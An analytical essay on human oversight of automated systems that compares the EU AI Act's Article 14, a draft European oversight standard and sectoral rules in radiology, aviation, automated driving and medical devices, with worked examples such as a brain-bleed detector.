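# Human Oversight of Automated Systems Across Sectors

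## What human oversight means and what a general method would have to fix

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an automated system and intervening to prevent or reduce harm from it. Hospitals, banks, airlines, vehicle makers and software companies all give people this task. Some do so because the law requires it, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and others because they do not trust the system to run alone. The people who do the job have many titles, such as operator, overseer or safety driver, and "supervisor" can stand for all of them. It is an open question whether one description of the job can serve every sector (a field of use with its own regulator, professions and rules) or whether each sector has to work out its own.

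### A radiologist and a bleed detector

When a patient with a head injury has a CT scan of the brain, software can check the images for signs of bleeding. If it finds any, it flags the scan and moves it up the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared one such product, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, for use only by clinicians qualified to read brain CT. They may not base a clinical decision on the software's result alone or treat a missing flag as proof that there is no bleed. The software never moves a scan down the list.

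*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention is the action that follows when monitoring reveals a risk: correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior, or having the system retrained. The radiologist monitors by reading the scan and comparing it with the software's flag, and intervenes by reporting a bleed that the software missed or by dismissing a false flag. Oversight requires both the understanding to notice an error and the power to act on it.

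Even in this small case, identifying the supervisor takes some care. In a nearly identical example, Gaube and colleagues class the radiologist who reads the flagged scans as a user of the tool. They assign oversight to a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual change in a system's accuracy. But they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient as a real-time overseer. The two descriptions are compatible because one person can both use a tool and be responsible for checking it. However, if a hospital never says which duty it has assigned, nobody may think that checking the tool is their job.

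### Where the idea came from

The idea of supervising a machine instead of steering it grew out of the problem of signal delay over long distances. An operator on Earth who moves a robot arm in space has to wait for the signal to travel out and back before seeing the result, so the operator must repeatedly move and wait, which is slow. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan attributes a way around this to work he and William Ferrell published in 1967. The human sends goals, constraints and plans, and a computer at the far end carries them out using its own sensors. Sheridan called this supervisory control, by analogy with a human supervisor who directs a subordinate and watches the results. It helped even without a delay, because the remote computer could react faster than a distant person when an object began to slip. It also let one person run several machines.

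*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to underwater vehicles. It also introduced a ten-level scale of automation, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked whether anyone could do the job that supervisory control described. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she pointed out that a designer who automates because operators seem unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. What remains is usually monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over, which is also when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators also need time to build up knowledge of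 the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. The operator must also check a controller that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a human can, and does so faster, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. A person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge thought this was "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

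For now, Bainbridge's ironies of automation affect radiologists less than plant operators. A radiologist who reads every scan keeps practising the skill needed to check the software, and the FDA's terms protect that practice by forbidding anyone to rule out a bleed based on the software's output alone. A hospital that let unflagged scans go unread would put its radiologists in the position of Bainbridge's plant operators, whose skills decline from lack of use.

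Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then split the ten-level scale by function, into four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The bleed detector does a great deal of analysis but no treatment, and a single number for "how automated" would hide that difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people gained most from automating the last stage, but only in normal running. When the automation failed, people who no longer did that part of the work themselves recovered less well. Critics have still found the scale too crude. In an essay hosted by the STS Roundtable, Ben Shneiderman objects that a single dimension only represents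 cases where more automation means less human control. He recalls that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

### In the loop and on the loop

At level 5 of that scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that this step changes the kind of role the person has, from authorizing an action to intervening in a process that runs by default, although the scale shows only one more increment.

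This gives a precise meaning to two phrases that people often use loosely. A human is *in the loop* when the system's output takes effect only after that person acts. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and the person can stop, change or reverse what it does. The test is whether an output would still take effect if the person were absent. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, however routine the signing. Someone who watches, sees nothing wrong and leaves the system alone has made no causal difference to that output, but Baum and Laux insist that this watching is a large part of good oversight, because the person would have stopped a bad output.

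The answer depends on the process. The radiologist is a gate for the diagnosis, but the software reorders the queue without approval. In one hospital study covered by the *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, the radiologists did not know that software was reordering their list. The median time to a report on flagged non-urgent scans fell from 512 minutes to 19, but the radiologists could not correct a reordering they did not know about. Timing can also change the roles. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 study of 375 emergency patients, the software's result took about 12 minutes on average and the radiologist's about 71. If an emergency doctor treats the patient based on the flag before the radiologist's result arrives, the radiologist is no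 longer a gate for the treatment, regardless of the hospital's protocol.

Baum and Laux also sort on-the-loop work by when it happens:

- **During operation.** The supervisor can step in before a particular output takes effect. A delay does not matter so long as the output waits for the review.
- **Afterwards.** The supervisor reviews logs or samples and changes how the system will behave next time. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for an AI learning assistant that 159 students were using. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers.
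- **In advance.** The supervisor sets the limits within which the system may act.

The bleed detector is an example of oversight in advance. The Annalise clearance file lists several alarm thresholds. For bleeding between the brain and the skull on thin-slice scans, the detector catches 91.4% of bleeds at the lowest threshold and correctly leaves 86.7% of the other scans unflagged. At the highest, it catches 86.5% and correctly leaves 96.9% unflagged. Someone has to choose between more missed bleeds and more false alarms. If the hospital makes that choice for its own patients and can revisit it, Baum and Laux would call it corrective involvement, but if nobody can revisit the choice, it is just design. They borrow two terms from EU law: the *provider* (here the software company) develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* (here the hospital) uses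 it. Of the three timings, only oversight during operation can change the outcome for the patient whose scan is on the screen.

The second dimension of their taxonomy is how the supervisor thinks. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could have reached the same judgement without the system, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram alongside the software's marks. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the judgement depends on how the system represents the case. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has formed over years of using a predictive alarm. Even a very good doctor in this position may be a poor independent check on the alarm, because both could miss the same kinds of cases.

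### Why a signature may not be a check

On this account, a person who must click "approve" on every output but exercises no judgement is in the loop and provides no oversight. Baum and Laux go further and place oversight proper entirely on the loop, so a radiologist who signs the report and also checks the software holds two roles. That distinction is partly a matter of definition, and a hospital could reasonably ignore it. Under either definition, a person's position in the chain of decisions does not show whether they are checking anything.

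The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reaches a similar view from the perspective of individual rights. It argues that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. To detect rubber-stamping, we need to know what people do when the system is wrong.

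The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them known to be incorrect. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, whatever their level of experience. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself.

*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's detection of rare events the longer they watch for them. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Automation bias can affect a radiologist on the first scan of the morning, with all the evidence in view, but vigilance decrement needs time and monotony. It should therefore affect a supervisor on the loop, who may have nothing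 to do for hours, more than a radiologist who has to read and report on each scan.

Both problems bear on trust, which is easy to confuse with trustworthiness. Trust is people's attitude towards a system, while *trustworthiness* is the degree to which the system has the properties its users need. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, a 2021 study at an academic medical centre, found that the bleed-detection software caught 88.4% of bleeds and so missed roughly one in nine. A radiologist who relaxes whenever there is no flag therefore trusts the software more than it deserves. Raising trust helps patients only when radiologists trust the software less than it deserves, as they do if they ignore every flag.

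### A requirement, a procedure and a pass mark

A general method of oversight could mean any of three things. A *requirement* states what must be true, for example that a person must be able to override the system. A *procedure* sets out the steps for designing the oversight: identifying the harms, deciding who watches for each, giving those people the information and authority they need, and checking that the arrangement works. A *pass mark* is a number, such as the share of the system's errors that the supervisor must catch, and people who agree on the requirement may still be far from agreeing on one.

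Head CT shows the gap well because the requirement for human review is hardly disputed. Under the FDA summary for InferRead CT Stroke.AI, republished by Innolitics, a radiologist must review each case by their standard process. The summary also gives a goal of 80% both for catching bleeds and for leaving clear scans unflagged. Another Innolitics page gives the same goal for syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage, which reached 95.0% and 93.1% on a test with 900 scans. The tests in the Annalise file compare the software's output with the verdicts of expert neuroradiologists and time how fast the alert arrives (81.6 seconds). These goals and tests all measure the software's performance, not how often a radiologist catches its mistakes.

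A pass mark for the radiologist might be worked out from what is known about the software. One product, cleared by the FDA in late 2025, catches 86.7% of bleeds and correctly leaves 88.7% of the other scans unflagged, as Hall (2025) reported in the trade press. If the hospital will tolerate one missed bleed per 1,000 scans and the radiologist confirms every correct flag, the share of the software's misses that the radiologist must catch depends on how common bleeding is. That varies a lot even within one hospital. At the medical centre in the 2021 study, the software there flagged about 6% of emergency scans and about 41% of inpatient scans. These figures suggest a rough comparison between a department where 5% of scans show bleeding and one where 40% do.

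| Per 1,000 scans | 5% show bleeding | 40% show bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the software misses | about 7 | about 53 |
| False flags | about 107 | about 68 |
| Share of flags that are false | 71% | 16% |
| Share of the misses the radiologist must catch | 85% | 98% |

The *base rate of errors*, the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, is almost the same in the two departments, at 11% and 12%, but the supervisor's job is different. In the first department, most flags are false, and a radiologist could easily learn to discount them. In the second, most flags are right, and the danger is missing a bleed in the unflagged scans, about one in eleven of which contains one.

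The pass mark also depends on how the hospital counts harm. If it tolerates missing 2% of all bleeds, instead of one bleed per 1,000 scans, the required catch rate is 85% in both departments. No fact about radiology settles which way of counting is right. Baum and Laux write that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A stricter mark also has a drawback, because checking takes time. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes one study in which false flags lengthened the median reading by 1 minute 14 seconds. The study's researchers concluded that the inefficiency might outweigh the benefit where scans are many and bleeds are few.

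All this variation arises within one task, one profession and one kind of software. Across sectors, even the requirement itself can be unworkable. Bainbridge noted that manual shutdown works if the process can wait several minutes while the operator thinks. Some failures in a pressurised-water reactor develop within seconds, and for those she wanted a reliable automatic response or no plant. An operator who has no time to override a system gains little from the right to do so. She advised weighing factors such as the speed and frequency of failure, the cost of shutting down and the qualities of the operator, which is closer to a procedure than to a rule.

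### Four positions

Supporters of a single specification argue that supervisors in every sector need the same things, mainly to understand the system and be able to stop it, so one set of duties can apply to all of them. Defenders of sectoral rules reply that the harms, the time available and the skills differ so much that only each sector's own regulator and professions can say what adequate oversight is. Others want a common method in which every sector follows the same steps but fills in its own risks, roles and numbers. Sceptics think that people cannot reliably oversee automated systems in any sector, and that requiring them to do so mostly provides false comfort and someone to blame.

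## The case for one specification across all sectors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to write one oversight rule for many sectors. The same five paragraphs cover software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, helps decide who gets public benefits or adjusts a patient's insulin. Supporters of this approach make three main arguments, some much stronger than others.

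One argument for a single specification is that human limits do not change with the sector. Vigilance decrement and automation bias do not appear to be confined to the jobs in which researchers have studied them. If so, a benefits officer needs protection from automation bias as much as a radiologist does. This is an inference from studies of one task at a time, and it is more reliable about whether the limits exist than about how large they are. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect that supervising an autonomous vehicle may take sustained vigilance over long periods, while supervisors in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. A general duty to guard against automation bias would still suit all these jobs, but a general limit of half an hour per shift would not.

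The spread of general-purpose models gives supporters another reason. The same language model can draft a radiology report, rank job applications and write software. Its typical faults, such as confident wrong answers, can appear in any of these uses, so the people overseeing it in every field need to know about them. EU enforcement partly reflects this. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, with exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own specific supervision. But the AI Act's oversight duties attach to a system with an intended purpose, so a model that a bank uses to score borrowers is part of a different system from the same model in a hospital. The person overseeing the bank's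 system has to recognise a bad lending decision, which takes more than knowing the model's faults.

The strongest argument, I think most people on either side would accept, concerns fields that have no strong regulator.

Aviation and medicine had rules on automation, and people to enforce them, long before the AI Act, but recruitment and education mostly did not. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists both recruitment and education among the fields where the Act treats stand-alone software as high-risk, along with biometrics, migration and access to essential services. If each of these fields had to write its own oversight rule, a rejected job applicant might wait a long time for one. However, this only supports a minimum rule for fields that have nothing better. It gives aviation regulators no reason to abandon more detailed rules, and the Act itself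 leaves the rules for aircraft, machinery and some other products to the laws on those products.

### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly a last layer of protection. Better data may reduce the number of families wrongly refused a benefit, and the supervisor is meant to catch the remaining wrongful refusals.

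Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. With an insulin pump, the provider might build in an alarm for unusual doses and tell the clinic to have a nurse review each week's record.

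Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency towards automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
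- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 lists what the supervisor must be able to do but sets no pass mark for how often they must succeed. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak target, since a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Only paragraph 5, on biometric identification, deals with a particular task.

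A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and illustrates the measures with two very different imaginary systems, one for granting social aid and the other a smart insulin pump. One measure is to explain the system in language that suits each person who deals with it. For the aid system, officials should see how accurately it predicts social exclusion and whether it treats similar families alike, and families who are refused should learn what would have to change for them to qualify. For the pump, doctors should be able to see whether the doses are having the right effect, and patients should get the kind of explanation their doctor would give at a check-up. The same instruction works for both systems, but the useful part of each example comes from knowledge of social aid or diabetes.

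### Who does the job, and from when

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider builds the system, and the provider may never meet the person who supervises it. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The German engineering association VDE counts several other duties in Article 26 as part of oversight: following the instructions for use, implementing the oversight measures, making sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending the system if a risk or malfunction arises.

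How much competence is "necessary" remains open. A hospital can point to a radiologist's licence, but a recruitment agency has no equivalent for the person who checks its ranking software. The duty is therefore vaguest in some of the fields that most need a general rule. The Digital Omnibus has also softened a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate duty in Article 26 to choose competent supervisors remains, and the amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying that article, which may clarify what "necessary" means.

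None of these oversight duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The aid system in the Spanish guide would therefore come under the rules eight months before the insulin pump.

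The duties apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for as long as its provider makes no significant change to the design, and the provider could keep selling new copies. For several years, then, the argument about fields without a strong regulator will be more about what the Act is meant to achieve than what it does.

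### The draft European standard

Article 14 is short, and the EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law, it can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so the burden is on the authorities to show that it does not.

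The draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is "not specific to any particular sector", according to the scope in the British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is likely to help a software company more than a bank deciding whom to appoint as supervisor. Standards bodies sell the full text, but the contents list in the German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is public and shows the structure.

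The main clause opens with risk management, with headings for identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting measures. This order is sensible because the time a supervisor has to react depends on the harm they are trying to prevent. Further headings cover overload and conflict, and the review of oversight assignments.

Another heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently accept that in some systems nobody can step in quickly enough, as in Bainbridge's reactor example. The contents list does not show which alternatives the draft allows. AESIA's general principle for this situation is that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be.

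The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, the supervisor looks at what the system has already done, as the university tutors did when they read an AI assistant's past conversations. In alert-triggered intervention, the supervisor acts when something prompts them to, and in continuous monitoring they watch throughout. A supervisor who relies on alerts will miss any problem that doesn't set one off, and one who watches all day will have trouble paying attention. These categories mostly match the timings that Baum and Laux distinguish, but the draft has no separate category for setting a system's limits in advance, so a hospital's choice of alarm threshold for a bleed detector has no clear place.

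There are also four intervention functions, whose names closely follow Article 14: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. In the ordinary meaning of the words, an official disregards a recommendation by deciding the case without it, and overrides it by replacing it with a different decision. Reversing means undoing a decision that has already taken effect, which is possible for a refused benefit but not for insulin already in the patient's body.

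The draft's scope has changed several times. In December 2025, AESIA still referred to a single planned part on logging, transparency and oversight. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) described Part 3 as covering both transparency and oversight. By the time BSI published the draft for comment on 30 July, oversight had its own part. The enquiry, when national bodies and the public comment, ran until 7 October in Germany, according to DIN.

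CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome. Two weeks after the German deadline, the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, listed only a standard on quality management as published and the rest as under development. Publication could come quickly, however. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, and the drafters then address the comments in the next version. If they use this route for prEN 18229-3, people who asked for firmer criteria in 2026 may have to wait for a second edition. The process has also been criticised as secretive. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request for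 more transparency, made on 27 November.

An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, is equally general. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring for all types of organisations. The draft reached the ballot stage in November 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German enquiry. No final version seems to have followed. A final version would still be guidance, which an organisation cannot breach in the way it can breach a requirement. The Commission prefers to build on international standards, but it asks for separate European ones where the international text does not match the Act.

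### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14 specifies a number only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

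The draft standard has a separate clause for these systems, with headings on technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications, the review process, documentation, and the independence and competence of the reviewers. No heading outside that clause mentions competence requirements for a supervisor.

A second reviewer helps much more when the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match only once in 100 cases. If the second reviewer copies the first half of the time, this rises to 5.5 in 100, which removes half the benefit of the second review. Look-alikes can cause a similar problem even when the reviewers never speak, since a face that fools one person will often fool another. Requiring both reviewers to agree also loses more true matches. If each wrongly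 rejects one true match in 20, the loss rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

Supporters of one specification can argue that paragraph 5 is just an exception to a sound general rule, because it adds to the general duties and leaves them in place. Legislators may have been able to require a two-person check here because biometric identification is a narrow enough task to specify what checking means. The output is a match, a person can compare the two faces, and the decision can often wait, whereas a two-person check on every dose from an insulin pump would be unworkable. The Act's recitals justify the extra check by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. That explanation seems less convincing, because a wrong insulin dose or a wrongly refused benefit can also have serious consequences, and Article 14 has no two-person rule for either.

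Article 14 is precise about only one task, so the general rule does have a limit. But the two-person check for that task applies to a football stadium and a shopping centre alike, and only the exemptions depend on the sector. This seems to support rules based on the type of task more than rules based on the sector.

### Whether almost any arrangement could pass

Outside biometrics, the main objection is that a rule this general excludes very little. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They worry especially about audits after the fact, when an organisation can present whatever it did as the best possible option.

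In a hypothetical benefits office, one official approves 300 automated decisions a day. The official has taken a course on the system's limitations, watched a video about automation bias and received a manual on interpreting the output. The screen has one button for rejecting a decision and another for suspending the system. The office can show something for every item in paragraph 4, yet the official has only a minute and a half for each decision in a working day of seven and a half hours. There may also be no outside assessor to object. Biometrics is the only stand-alone high-risk field in the European Union's list of codes for assessment bodies, and providers in the other fields generally assess their own systems.

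Defenders of the standard can reply that it does not have to name the right arrangement if it sets out a process for choosing measures based on the risks. The headings of prEN 18229-3 fit this description. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives May 2026 as the date its companion on risk management, prEN 18228, goes out for enquiry. The two systems in the Spanish guide illustrate how the same steps could produce different oversight. The answers below are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

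| Step | Insulin pump | Aid-granting system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | A faulty sensor leads to an overdose | The system refuses an eligible family |
| Time to react | Minutes to hours | Days or weeks |
| Can a person step in before the harm? | Not reliably, as the patient may be asleep | Yes, if the decision waits for review |
| Main measure | Alerts, plus later review by a doctor | Review of refusals before they take effect |
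| Main intervention | Move to a safe state | Override or reverse the refusal |

This reply is partly convincing. If an office names wrongful refusal as a risk and accepts that families need the money within weeks, but plans to review a sample only once a year, its plan contradicts itself. An auditor can see this without expertise in social aid. An auditor could also ask how long a proper check takes and compare the answer with a minute and a half.

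The process is much less effective against an office that is consistent but wrong. If the office says that a minute and a half is enough, only evidence of how many bad refusals the official catches can refute it. The draft has a heading on testing for automation bias, but a test needs a result that counts as failure, and Article 14 gives no figure that would define one. The presumption of conformity makes this more serious, because once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, an authority that suspects the official of rubber-stamping will have to prove that the arrangement breaks the law even though the provider followed the standard.

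Even the requirement to have a safe state depends on knowledge of the sector. Stopping an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can become dangerously ill. Suspending the aid system prevents further wrongful refusals but may leave every applicant unpaid. A general standard can require both providers to define a safe state, but defining one requires knowledge of diabetes or welfare payments.

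## The case for rules made sector by sector

People who favour sectoral rules think that most of what Article 14 requires depends on knowledge of the sector. For example, defining the safe state of an insulin pump requires medical knowledge. Intervening is also a different job for a pilot with a few seconds to act than for a loan officer with a few days, so supporters of sectoral rules would let each sector's regulator and professions define it.

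Sectors differ most obviously in how much time a supervisor has to act. They also differ in whether the supervisor learns the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the official who reviews refusals gets little practice at telling good ones from bad. It also matters whether anyone can undo the act, because a later review cannot help a patient who has already received a fatal dose. Finally, some sectors license their supervisors, so a regulator can test their skill and stop them from working, but many do not.

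Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices have some of the most developed rules on human oversight. These rules contain fewer numerical requirements than one might expect, and much of their strength comes from institutions such as licensing bodies and accident investigators.

### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by who decides and who acts. Its concept paper of March 2024 describes three levels:

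- Level 1 is assistance. The system adds to the person's own abilities (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B), but the person takes every decision and carries out every action.
- Level 2 is teaming. The system can choose and carry out actions, while the person can override it at any time and stays accountable. In *cooperation* (2A), the system follows a fixed division of tasks to help the person reach their own goal. In *collaboration* (2B), the two share a goal and can divide the tasks differently as the situation changes.
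- Level 3 is advanced automation. The system has full authority to decide and act, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or has no part in it (3B).

The pilot is in the loop at Level 1 and can be on the loop at Level 2. EASA's example of collaboration is a descent in which the AI system manages the speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Only one of them may handle a given task at a time, so the pilot doesn't touch the throttles unless they reassign the task of managing speed.

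The supervisors are mainly flight crew and air traffic controllers, who already hold licences. EASA adds AI awareness training for all staff, including top management. The designer must allow "timely intervention", given how much information the supervisor has to take in and how critical the proposed action is, but EASA does not specify a number of seconds. Aviation has firmer numbers for particular equipment. For example, pilots have about five seconds to start responding when a collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend.

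Some of EASA's guidance would make little sense outside a cockpit or a control room. The system should detect when the person is making a poor decision under time pressure, perhaps from the stress in their voice, and warn them. The person and the system therefore check each other, much as two pilots do. If an AI system replaces one of two people, EASA wants a review of the cross-checking procedures to ensure that they work at least as well as before.

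The designer must also show, through user trials and testing, that the system's picture of the situation matches the person's. EASA also prohibits some uses for now. If a system learned from labelled examples, its AI components cannot be at the two highest levels of safety criticality. If it learned from unlabelled data, EASA accepts only components whose failure would have minor effects. These limits may protect passengers more than any duty on the pilot, because they work even if nobody notices an error.

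None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. Responsibility at that level seems unsettled, because EASA (2026) lists it among the questions for regulators in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In the same paper, EASA warns that simply putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

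Supporters of a single specification could cite some of this work as support for their view. EASA wrote the proposed rules in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and it started with general requirements and left the details of each aviation domain for later.

### Road vehicles

In a car, the supervisor may be anyone with a driving licence, which shows that they could once drive but not that they can supervise an automated car.

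In June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The text for the first group, draft UN Regulation No. 185, could take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

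A *fallback user* is a person who must be ready to take over when the system asks. Under an earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule allows, it covers about 360 metres in that time. The car needs to be able to stop itself because the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill. A stop button alone would be a poor safeguard, since a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

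The new rules also deal with attention. The amendments in *ADS* (2026), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, include a correction to a clause about gaze on the area relevant to driving. The clause suggests that eye direction is one sign of whether a person is attentive.

Approval of automated driving systems depends less on fixed tests than approval of most car parts. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), and monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is on the road. The competence of the approving authority is therefore very important. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive approvals from abroad, the UK's representative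 said they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to rely on another country's judgement that a takeover arrangement works.

The same reports contain good evidence for the sectoral position. Expert groups reviewed the existing vehicle rules to see whether they suited automated driving, and proposed 93 amendments. A general law on AI could not have produced these amendments, because only people who know vehicle rules can find the places where the rules depend on there being a driver.

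However, the sector's own rules leave a large gap on remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a vehicle that cannot handle a situation on its own. UNECE's *ADS IWG*, a list of future work from the group that drafted the rules, includes remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions do not address. The UN rules therefore do not settle what training a remote assistant needs, how many vehicles one person may help or how much signal delay is acceptable. Any answers have to come from national law or the companies. The list also marks the switch from automated driving to driver assistance as needing improvement, because a passenger who could ignore the road must then start supervising the vehicle and watching the road constantly.

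The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also points out that a vehicle's technical ability to drive itself does not ensure that an ordinary person knows how to operate it safely.

### Medical devices

The manufacturer of a medical device defines its intended users, so the supervisor can be a specialist or a patient. Only qualified clinicians may use the bleed detector, but a teenager with diabetes may be the one who notices that an insulin pump is giving the wrong dose.

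The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error. Manufacturers must consider users' knowledge, experience, education and training, and where the device will be used. For an insulin pump, this could mean an alarm loud enough to wake someone. As in aviation, the general rule doesn't set a response time in seconds, because the time available depends on the device and the illness.

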